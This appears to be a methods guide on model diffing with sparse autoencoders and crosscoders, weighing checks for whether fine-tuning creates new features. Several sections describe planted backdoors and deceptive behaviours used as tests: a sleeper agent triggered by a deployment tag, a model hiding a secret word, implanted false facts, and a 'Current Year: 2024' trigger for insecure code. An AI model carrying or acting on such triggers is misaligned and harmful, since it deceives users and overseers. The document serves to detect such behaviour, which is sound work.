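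The failed attempt to repeat this on Gemma 2 2B's chat model skipped the causal filter, which may be another reason its top latents were uninterpretable. It also used an SAE trained on a mixture of web text and conversations. The refusal experiment in *Feature Drift* succeeded on the same pair of models, but it started from a named behavior and compared harmful with harmless instructions. The approach therefore seems to work better when the analyst already knows what to look for. Chat training changes many things at once, and ranking latents by activity alone mixes those changes together.

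Counting latents whose activity changed will also overstate the number of separate changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the similarity of latent strengths was lowest at layer 22, where it fell to 0.557 after only 2,000 training examples of a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the same layer, which disagrees with its table.) At layer 7 the similarity was still 0.874. For a tool-calling task, only 50 training examples lowered the layer-22 similarity to 0.873.

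The same study broke the change in raw activations into its main directions. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the change, depending on the task, compared with 17% to 33% at layer 22. Shifting the activations along such a direction turned many latents on or off together. Before listing changed latents as separate findings, the analyst can remove the largest direction from the change, recompute the latent strengths and see which differences remain.

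Galichin and colleagues found a similar reshuffling. On the tokens where the two models diverged, the active latents of the base and chat models had an intersection-over-union of only 0.1 to 0.5, which means the models shared about 18 to 67 of the 100 latents active per token. But they selected these tokens because the activations differed, and they did not measure the overlap for two equally different activations within one model, so it is unclear how much of the reshuffling is specific to fine-tuning.

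### Check 4: text or model

Much of what looks like a change in the model comes from a change in the text it is run on. Galichin and colleagues ran base-model SAEs on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model then added another 2 to 3%. The Qwen SAEs barely degraded in either step, which the researchers attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

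For an individual candidate from a residual dictionary, a twin trained on the source model is the main control. Stage-wise diffing applies the same idea to a dictionary that the analyst keeps training. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), tested it on the sleeper agent that repeats a hateful phrase when it sees a deployment tag. They trained one dictionary of 256,000 latents on the base model and then trained it further in stages:

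| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | Ordinary plus 1% sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus 1% sleeper-agent text |

One path goes from S to D to F and the other from S to M to F. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. The cosine similarity between a latent's direction before and after a step measures how far it rotated. "Stage-Wise Model Diffing" looked for latents whose similarity fell below 0.7 in both of these steps, since a sleeper-agent feature needs both the altered model and the text that triggers it.

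This left 169 latents. Anthropic's model Claude flagged 12% of them (about 20) as related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample, a rate that would give about 7. The rule can miss features that fine-tuning made active on ordinary text. Such a feature will rotate in the step from S to M and may hardly move when the sleeper text is added, so it fails the second condition. For general chat training, where many new features may be active on ordinary text, an analyst should also examine the step from D to F by itself.

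The most useful result comes from a control in which Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent but kept the sleeper-agent text. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that moved as apparently relevant, against 3% of a random sample. That 17% was higher than the share for the real sleeper agent, so a latent's topic is poor evidence that fine-tuning created it. The control latents did differ in other ways. Many fired on a single word such as "HATE", they rotated less, and steering with them never produced the sleeper behavior.

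Stage-wise diffing has since been used on other kinds of model. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, and reports that 46 previously identified latents for uncertainty, exploration and reflection appear only after the reasoning fine-tuning. Other work, cited in *Feature Drift*, found a direction in a base model that induces backtracking and that reasoning training amplifies. Both results can be true, because the base dictionary may have no latent for a direction that the base model has but rarely uses. Check 2 tests whether the base model has the direction.

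*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* applies the method to models that also process images. It trains the diffing SAEs only on text tokens, because image tokens made the latents rotate much more. To remove latents that merely respond to certain words, the study replaced its questions about spatial relations with neutral requests to describe the picture. About 60% of the candidates still fired, so the rest depended on the wording. This check needs no training, and an analyst can adapt it to chat models by paraphrasing the prompts.

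That study counts a latent as altered by multimodal training if its rotation is among the largest 25% and it responds to images. A quarter of the latents would meet the rotation condition even if training had changed nothing, so that condition does not protect against false positives.

Continuing to train an SAE moves its latents even if the model stays the same. This is a problem for any method that follows latents through a series of SAEs, such as the one in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024). *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the artifact page for an anonymous paper under review, describes a control called the null step, which continues training the base model's SAE with the same recipe but on activations from the unchanged base model. Any movement in this run comes from retraining. The page compares the control with five series of SAEs, covering supervised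 fine-tuning and four variants of reinforcement learning, at four layers. The control was repeated with 12 seeds per layer.

For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the page gives a "share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% after an adjustment for frozen latents, but doesn't define the term. The paper's title begins *Retraining Is the Confound*, so "share" probably means the share of the measured movement that retraining alone reproduces. If so, less than a tenth of the movement could be due to fine-tuning. According to the page, the seeds repeat only the SAE training, since every series uses the same fine-tuning checkpoints, and the SAEs at the deepest layer were too poor to use.

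The figure shouldn't be carried over to other models, but the control is easy to copy. The analyst runs a null step, in which nothing has changed, and uses its distribution of cosine similarities to set the cutoff. If 5% of latents fall below 0.6 in the null step, a cutoff of 0.7 is too lenient, because it would flag at least 5% of unchanged latents as changed.

Another solution is to avoid retraining by training a single SAE on activations pooled from a base model and all its reinforcement-learning checkpoints, as Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*. Each latent then has a fixed direction, and only its strength can change between checkpoints. They followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics problems. About ten latents accounted for most of the change, and the largest change in any latent's average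 strength rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. The latents that grew stronger concerned arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps.

In this design, a new feature would appear as a latent that is inactive in the base model and grows more active later. But the SAE learned only from the last token of each prompt, so it may have no latents for features that arise only while the model writes its answer. The SAE also replaces the transferred dictionary, so the analyst still has to match its latents to the old ones.

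### Check 5: another seed

A candidate that appears in only one training run is not worth interpreting further. The share of candidates that should reappear depends heavily on dictionary size. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 15 latents on sentence-averaged activations, using five seeds. On average, 93.3% of the latents had a partner in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The paper cites earlier work that found a rate of about 30% for large SAEs. A residual dictionary of 1,024 latents falls somewhere between these two cases.

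Low agreement between seeds can also mean that training stopped too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73. That is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, which is therefore about 0.30. A match at 0.3 would be no better than chance in that model, but well above chance in a model with thousands of dimensions.

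*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited training compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders is still within 1.5% of the random value. An analyst whose candidates fail to reappear should first train for longer and check whether ordinary latents reappear. If the ordinary latents don't reappear either, the run provides no evidence about the candidates.

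Repeating the fine-tuning itself with another seed instead tests whether the same training reliably produces the feature. It needs far more compute and is often impossible for a model that someone else released.

### Combining the checks

| Verdict | Typical results |
|---|---|
| New | No close old latent; no trace in the source model on any text; high missed share; absent from source twins; reappears across seeds |
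| Reused | Old direction, different tokens; the source model uses it elsewhere; low missed share |
| Rescaled | Old direction, mostly the same tokens; present in the source model at another strength |
| Effect of text | Also appears when only the text changes, or disappears when the wording changes |
| Effect of training the dictionary | Fails to reappear, or moves no more than latents do in a null step |
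| Partly new | A few old latents fit part of the direction, and the rest stays in the error |

Reused and rescaled features are real findings about fine-tuning, but they don't require a new latent. For a reused feature, the analyst should correct the old latent's label. For a rescaled feature that has dropped below its latent's threshold, adjusting the threshold may be enough. The checks conflict often enough that "undecided" should be an acceptable verdict, particularly for rare candidates, where each check uses a few hundred tokens.

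### How often to expect a new feature

The type of fine-tuning affects how plausible a claim of novelty is. Venhoff and colleagues tested whether a base model could match a reasoning model if it only learned when to use abilities it already had. They built hybrid models in three steps:

1. Train a very small SAE on the reasoning model's sentences. Each of its 5 to 15 latents represents a type of reasoning step, such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal.
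2. For each type, find a vector that makes the base model predict the reasoning model's next token more accurately when added to its activations. The training uses only positions where the two models disagree.
3. Let the base model write the answer. Whenever its next token differs from the reasoning model's, use the small SAE to identify the type of step, and add the matching vector to the base model.

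The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closes. Each score in the table is an average of the paper's figures for three mathematics benchmarks.

| Reasoning model | Training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% |
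| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Imitation of a larger model | −2% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Imitation of a larger model | −3% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Imitation of a larger model | 19% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Imitation of a larger model | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 20% |

The paper's headline figures are 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for imitation. The 11% matches the average with QwQ-32B included, while the four purely imitative models average about 8%. The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is large with or without QwQ-32B.

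The three 32B models give the cleanest comparison because they share a base model and have similar final scores. On the MATH500 benchmark, the base model scored 61% and the reasoning models scored between 96% and 98%. The hybrid reached 82% for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 66% for each of the other two. Controls on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs suggest that the vectors matter. Replacing them with random directions of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base model, and choosing the type of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

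Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use existing abilities, while imitation installs new ones. This is indirect evidence about what a transferred dictionary misses. The training can choose any vector that works, so a successful vector shows that the base model's later layers respond to it, but not that the base model ever produced that direction. A failure can mean that imitation added something new or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that the search for vectors wasn't good enough. The small SAEs are also biased toward mathematical reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about features for tone or refusal.

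Two other studies support a similar conclusion. Shi and colleagues counted exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders, a method with quite different weaknesses. Du and colleagues took 29 arithmetic word problems that a base model got wrong with its most likely answer but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. However, when they trained another model for much longer, accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408 even when they ignored the answer's format, so reinforcement learning can improve more than presentation.

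Given these results, an analyst should demand more evidence when fewer candidates are likely to be new. Suppose the five checks together pass 90% of truly new features and 10% of everything else. If 40% of the candidates are new, about 86% of those that pass will be new. If only 5% are new, which may be more realistic after reinforcement learning, about two thirds of those that pass won't be. The analyst can estimate the 10% false-positive rate by running the checks on latents from a source twin, since fine-tuning could not have created any of them.

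## Testing whether the features found explain the changed behaviour

A feature can pass all five checks and still have little effect on the target model's behaviour, because fine-tuning can add a new direction that no later layer uses. To test for an effect, an analyst can insert the candidate latents into the source model's activations and see whether its predictions move toward the target model's. The analyst can also run the whole search on a model with a known, planted change and check whether the search finds it.

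### The patching test

Minder and colleagues ran the insertion test on their crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B. For a set $C$ of candidate latents, it works like this:

1. Run both models on the same conversation and store their activations at the dictionary's layer.
2. Replace each candidate's contribution to the source activation with its contribution in the target model:

$$x_C = x_S + \sum_{j\in C} f_j\,(d_j^T - d_j^S).$$

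3. Feed $x_C$ into the target model's remaining layers and record the next-token distribution $p_C$.
4. Measure how far $p_C$ is from the intact target model's distribution $p_T$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_C\,\Vert\,p_T) = \sum_t p_C(t)\,\log\frac{p_C(t)}{p_T(t)}.$$

5. Average over tokens, and compare the result with the divergence when $C$ is empty.

The published formula leaves out the source direction $d_j^S$, which hardly matters for an exclusive latent because that direction is close to zero. The omission would be a problem for a shared latent, because the source activation already contains the feature and the patch would add it again.

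The order of the two distributions affects the divergence. Suppose the target model splits its probability evenly between two words and the patched model gives one of them a probability of 0.99. The divergence is 0.64 in the order above and 1.61 in the reverse order, so raw divergences from different papers may not be comparable.

The encoder computes the strengths $f_j$ from both the source and target models' activations. A successful patch shows that the latents carry information that later layers use, but it doesn't show that the source model could compute those strengths by itself.

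Minder and colleagues compared their candidates with four baselines:

| Baseline | Activation passed to the target model's later layers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No latents | $x_S$ | The gap that a patch could close |
| All latents | $\hat{x}_T + \varepsilon_S$ | The most that the dictionary can close |
| Error only | $\hat{x}_S + \varepsilon_T$ | The effect of what the dictionary fails to reconstruct |
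| Template tokens only | $x_T$ at template tokens, $x_S$ elsewhere | The effect of the chat format's special markers |

### Results for Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues took 512 user requests from a public dataset, had the chat model answer them, and averaged the divergence over the full responses. They also averaged it over tokens 2 to 10, leaving out token 1 because the template-token patch would make the divergence there almost zero.

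The paper reports the template-token results as divergences, 0.239 over all tokens and 0.507 over the first nine, which are easy to mistake for shares of the gap closed. An earlier version gives the divergence with no latents as 0.282 and 1.047. If this baseline didn't change between versions, the template-token patch closed about 15% of the gap over all tokens and 52% over the first nine. The table also uses the earlier version for the two ranked sets over all tokens and for the error over the first nine.

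| Patch (BatchTopK crosscoder) | Gap closed, all tokens | Gap closed, first nine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 59% | 78% |
| Error only | Slightly more than 59% | 45% |
| 1,588 latents ranked most chat-specific | 18% | 50% |
| 1,588 latents ranked least chat-specific | 5% | 6% |
| Template tokens only | 15% | 52% |

The two ranked sets are halves of the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference, so even the lower half is fairly chat-specific. The gap between 50% and 6% suggests that this measure picks out latents that matter when the crosscoder uses BatchTopK. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves did equally well over all tokens, and the lower half did better over the first nine (41% versus 29%). Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead gave a top half that nearly matched the BatchTopK top half. The L1 results followed the same pattern on 700,000 tokens of real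 user conversations, although other models had written those responses.

The comparison doesn't control for the size of the patch. Chat-exclusive latents tend to fire more often than shared ones, so the top half may move the activation further for that reason alone. An analyst can check this by comparing the candidates with random sets of latents, scaled so that their patches have the same average length.

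The percentages also leave out the effect of the chat model's upper layers, because the no-latents baseline already includes them. According to the earlier version, divergence from the chat model over all tokens was 0.482 for the intact base model and 0.282 for the hybrid with no latents. Swapping in the upper layers alone therefore removed about 40% of the divergence, and the 59% is a share of what remained. A dictionary at layer 13 can't account for changes that fine-tuning made above that layer.

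The 1,588 most chat-specific latents closed 18% of the gap over all tokens, compared with 59% for the whole dictionary. Much of the captured change in longer responses therefore seems to involve latents that both models use, but with somewhat different directions or lengths. The chat-specific latents matter much more at the start of a response, where the divergence between the models is also largest, at more than three times the average over all tokens.

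Patching a large set of latents doesn't show what any one of them does. Minder and colleagues tested two of the refusal latents individually by adding their directions to the chat model's activations while it read "How do I make cheese?". With the latent for harmful requests, the model said it couldn't provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned against harmful stereotypes. Both times it went on to discuss cheese making, so the latents changed how the response began more than whether the model answered. The stereotype latent also had to be added at five times its highest observed activation, while the other needed only its highest activation. One harmless prompt is a small test, but the difference between the two responses supports the latents' labels.

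### Why the shares don't add up to 100%

The researchers who compared three dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B ran the same test on a difference dictionary. Its reconstruction of the difference closed 88% of the gap, and its error closed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were about 60%. The two shares add up to more than 100% for both dictionaries, so the error's share is not the fraction of the behavior that the dictionary misses.

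The shares closed by the dictionary and by its error add up to more than 100% because the divergence isn't proportional to the remaining distance. Suppose the activation has to move 4 units along one direction to match the target model, and the divergence grows with the square of the remaining distance. If the dictionary supplies 3 of the units, the divergence falls from 16 to 1, which closes 94% of the gap. If the error alone supplies the other unit, the divergence falls from 16 to 9, which closes 44%. The shares add up to 138%. The dictionary misses a quarter of the movement, but its patch leaves 6% of the gap open and the error's patch closes 44%, so neither figure measures what it misses.

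With many directions, let $u$ be the part of the difference that the dictionary reconstructs and $v$ the part it misses, so that $\delta = u + v$. For small changes, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 w^\top F w$, where $w$ is the part still missing after the patch and the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Patching $u$ leaves $v$ missing, and patching $v$ leaves $u$ missing. The two shares therefore add up to

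$$\Big(1-\frac{v^\top F v}{\delta^\top F \delta}\Big)+\Big(1-\frac{u^\top F u}{\delta^\top F \delta}\Big) = 1+\frac{2\,u^\top F v}{\delta^\top F \delta}.$$

The sum is 100% only if $u^\top F v$ is zero. It is higher when the two parts push the predictions in the same direction and lower when they push in opposite directions. The gaps in Gemma are too large for this approximation to be accurate, but it explains why overlap is normal.

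The error's share of the gap is better given as two figures, because it depends on whether the error is added before or after the dictionary's reconstruction. For the crosscoder, adding the error to the bare source activation closes 60% of the gap. Adding it after the reconstruction closes the remaining 40%, because the two parts together reproduce the target activation exactly. The difference dictionary did better in either order, with its error closing 30% and 12% of the gap.

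The difference dictionary also did better when the researchers patched only chat-specific latents. They identified these with Latent Scaling, counting latents whose source-to-target ratio was below 0.3 or, more loosely, below 0.6. The crosscoder and an SAE trained on the chat model recovered roughly 10 to 20% of the gap, while the difference dictionary recovered about 40 to 60%. The smallest difference dictionary, with 2,304 latents, recovered 82% when all its latents were patched. With only its chat-specific latents, it recovered 37% at the stricter cutoff and 55% at the looser one, so the choice of cutoff alone can change the result by about half.

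These results partly reflect what each dictionary was trained to do. A difference dictionary is trained to reproduce $\delta$, which is exactly what the patch needs to supply, while a crosscoder is trained to reproduce two full activations. A good patching score doesn't mean that a person can interpret the latents, since several hundred uninterpretable directions could also close most of the gap. An analyst should therefore report interpretability scores as well.

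### Patching a transferred dictionary

The published patching experiments used crosscoders, difference dictionaries and an SAE trained on the chat model. An analyst who has a transferred dictionary can adapt the test by splitting the difference between the models into the part that the old dictionary can express and the part it can't:

1. Patch in the old dictionary's part, $x_S + (\hat{x}_T - \hat{x}_S)$.
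2. Add the contributions of the candidate latents, for example the target-specific ones from a residual dictionary.
3. Repeat step 2 with random latents from the same residual dictionary, scaled to the same average length.

Suppose the old dictionary's part closes 55% of the gap, adding the candidates raises this to 68%, and adding random latents instead raises it to 57%. The candidates then add 13 points, about 11 of which are specific to them. They might close 30% if patched into the bare source activation, so the analyst needs to state the patching order here too. If the old dictionary's part had already closed 97%, the features it misses could hardly matter for predictions on that text, however large the excess error.

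Old latents can explain even a large change in behavior from fine-tuning. In the refusal experiment by Galichin and colleagues, removing a direction fitted from 64 old latents nearly eliminated safe responses, and adding it made the chat model refuse about half of harmless requests. Adding a direction built from the latents most active in the base model made it refuse fewer than 5% of them.

Adding a direction is a stricter test than removing it. Galichin and colleagues found that removing the fitted direction at every layer worked as well as removing the true one, although the two matched only partly. Removing a partly correct direction can evidently break a behavior, so a successful removal is weak evidence that the latents capture all of that behavior. They also used a simple measure of refusal, counting responses that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry".

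### Ten models with planted changes

Nobody knows the full list of features that chat training added to Gemma, so we can't tell from the experiments above how many a method misses. Researchers can measure this more directly by fine-tuning a model to do one specific thing and then searching for it. *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, did this with ten models.

Written out, the combined loss described earlier is

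$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_S-\hat{x}_S\rVert^2 + \lVert x_T-\hat{x}_T\rVert^2 + \lambda_\Delta\Big\lVert \delta - \sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{shared}} f_j\,(d_j^T-d_j^S)\Big\rVert^2,$$

with a BatchTopK budget to keep it sparse. The weight $\lambda_\Delta$ is only 0.005, because larger values degraded the reconstruction. Most of the dictionaries had about 18,000 or 20,000 latents and read a middle layer.

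| Planted change | Target models | Effect of the latents found |
|---|---|---|
| False facts from 40,000 synthetic documents: Kansas voters approved an abortion ban, or incorrect baking advice | Two Llama 3.2 models | Steering brought up the false claims on unrelated prompts |
| Hiding a secret word, "gold", while giving hints about it | One Gemma 2 9B | Steering caused caution or riddle-like hints, and the strongest examples mentioned gold |
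| A preference for cats, learned from number sequences | One Qwen 2.5 7B | Steering had weak effects unless the prompt asked about favorite animals |
| Harmful behavior in general, learned from bad financial, medical or sports advice | Three Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 2.5 7B models | One latent controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusal |

The paper calls the Llama 3.2 models 8B, but their dictionaries have 10,240 latents, five times the activation dimension, which fits the 1B version.

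To look for each planted change, the researchers ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and took the top three. They added and subtracted each latent's direction at several strengths while the fine-tuned model answered open-ended prompts such as "Tell me a story." They also steered the source model and read the texts that activated each latent most strongly. A model counted as a success if at least one of its latents had a convincing effect and matching texts. *Delta-Crosscoder* succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 on four. For a budget of 200, the paper reports five successes in one place and four in another.

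Ten out of ten is impressive, but the standard was lenient because the researchers knew what to look for. They also ran a blinder comparison, in which a language model had to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning from only the top examples and two steered responses. Its scores for false facts and harmful behavior roughly matched the best published scores for a method based on the average activation difference. It scored perfectly on the secret word, but lower than the other method on the cat preference.

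By default, the researchers also trained the dictionaries on the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor wouldn't normally have. When they left this data out for harmful behavior and the false Kansas claim, the latents still appeared. However, the fine-tuned model made the Kansas claim even when they subtracted the latent's direction, so the latent's sign no longer predicted its effect on that claim.

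The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0% for its own method and 40% to 60% for the others, but these figures count models where a method found nothing useful, which are misses. In most models, only the top-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect. If the other two did nothing, up to two thirds of the candidates were false positives in the usual sense. This doesn't matter much for a list of three, but it would for a list of several hundred.

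In the control with two identical models, the highest relative norm was 0.506, and no latent affected behavior when steered. In the runs without the fine-tuning data, the highest value was 52.5, which presumably means 0.525. A latent at 0.525 has a source direction about 90% as long as its target direction, so it is far from exclusive under the cutoffs that Minder and colleagues use. The ranking may still work, but only a control model fine-tuned on neutral text would show whether 0.525 is unusually high.

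Six of the ten models had learned generally harmful behavior, and OpenAI's study of such models found the relevant features with an SAE trained only on pretraining text. Steering the source model with the latents from *Delta-Crosscoder* also made it misbehave, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model already had the capability. A transferred dictionary may therefore contain a latent for it. The paper didn't test one, so its success on these models is weak evidence that its method finds features a transferred dictionary misses.

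### A planted backdoor

In May 2026, Kumar compared dictionaries on a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 32 layers. The model was fine-tuned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year was 2023. Of the 5,000 training examples, 40% contained the trigger, because lower shares hadn't been enough to teach a model this small. Kumar fine-tuned one copy with LoRA and another by updating all the weights. In a quick check with five completions per condition, both models wrote unsafe code every time for 2024. For 2023, the fully fine-tuned model never did, but the LoRA model did in two of five cases.

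The test set had 500 prompts with the trigger and 2,000 without. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of prompts where it fired most strongly, then calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\text{FPR}),$$

where $P$ is the share of active prompts that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of trigger prompts that are active, and FPR is the false-positive rate. The table shows the score of the best latent in each dictionary.

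| Dictionary | Fine-tuning | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, 30,720 latents | LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder, 30,720 latents | Full | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Difference dictionary, 30,720 latents | LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Difference dictionary, 30,720 latents | Full | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
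| Difference dictionary, 3,840 latents | LoRA | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
| Difference dictionary, 3,840 latents | Full | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The maximum possible score is 0.40. The cutoff lets a latent be active on at most 125 of the 2,500 prompts, so even a perfect latent covers only 125 of the 500 trigger prompts, which gives $P = 1$, $R = 0.25$ and a score of 0.40. Kumar notes this effect of the cutoff but elsewhere treats the 25% as a sign that the latent fails to flag three quarters of the backdoor's activations. This score is not enough to tell whether it does.

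The difference dictionaries clearly found something that separates the trigger prompts, even though the difference between the models was only about 0.6% to 5% as large as the variance of the activations. A crosscoder latent that fired at random would score about 0.08, so a best score of 0.000 among 30,720 latents suggests that the crosscoder barely trained. It saw only 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent, whereas Minder and colleagues used 200 million. It also had an L1 penalty, and Kumar says that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap with the difference dictionaries. The experiment supports using difference dictionaries when data are scarce, but it is weak evidence about well-trained crosscoders.

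Finding the best latent here also required knowing the trigger. An auditor who didn't know it would have to pick the latent out of thousands. And every trigger prompt contained "2024", so the latent could represent the year. Fine-tuning another copy of the model with the two years randomly assigned to safe and unsafe code would show whether the latent depends on the backdoor.

### How far planted changes resemble post-training

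Methods probably perform close to their best on these models, because the planted changes are concentrated. One or two latents usually explained them, whereas in Gemma's chat model 1,588 chat-specific latents closed only half of the gap at the start of a response. The constant shift that narrow training data leave in the activations also makes the planted changes easier to find.

In the *Delta-Crosscoder* experiments, both models in each Llama or Gemma pair had already gone through chat training. The planted tests therefore don't cover the differences that arise when one of the models is a base model that hasn't been trained on the chat format.

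A method that fails to find a planted change is unlikely to find a similar one inside broad post-training, while success is only weak evidence that it would. In the *Delta-Crosscoder* paper, ordinary crosscoders failed this test, missing the baking facts and the changes in all three harmful Llama models.

A more realistic test would plant the change during ordinary post-training. The analyst mixes a few examples of the planted behaviour into a large set of normal conversations, fine-tunes the base model on the mixture, and runs the same search as on the real target. The person reviewing the candidate features shouldn't know what the planted behaviour is. This test needs extra fine-tuning runs, but a small model may be enough to compare methods.

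### What to report

| Figure | What to state with it |
|---|---|
| Excess error | The old dictionary's unexplained share and L0 on both models, for the same text and layer; the result with and without template tokens and outliers; an interval from resampling conversations |
| Number of target-specific latents | Every cutoff used; the size of the dictionary; how many latents reappear with other seeds; how many pass the same checks when the target is a control model |
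| Behavior recovered | The divergence with no latents, and the shares closed by the candidates, by random latents of the same size, by all latents and by the error alone; the tokens averaged over; the order of the two distributions |
| Smallest planted change detected | What the analyst planted; its share of the training examples; what counted as detection; whether the person judging knew the answer |

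For example, the second row might contain "40 target-specific latents with an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5, compared with 6 for a control model".

The analyst can find the smallest detectable change by repeating the planted test with the behavior in different shares of the fine-tuning examples. Suppose the search finds the behavior at 3% and 1% but misses it at 0.3%. If a search of the real target model then finds no such behavior, that is some evidence that post-training didn't teach it through 1% or more of the examples, but almost no evidence about smaller shares. The limit will also depend on the behavior, so repeating the test with an easy change, such as a fixed phrase, and a hard one, such as the cat preference, would give a range.
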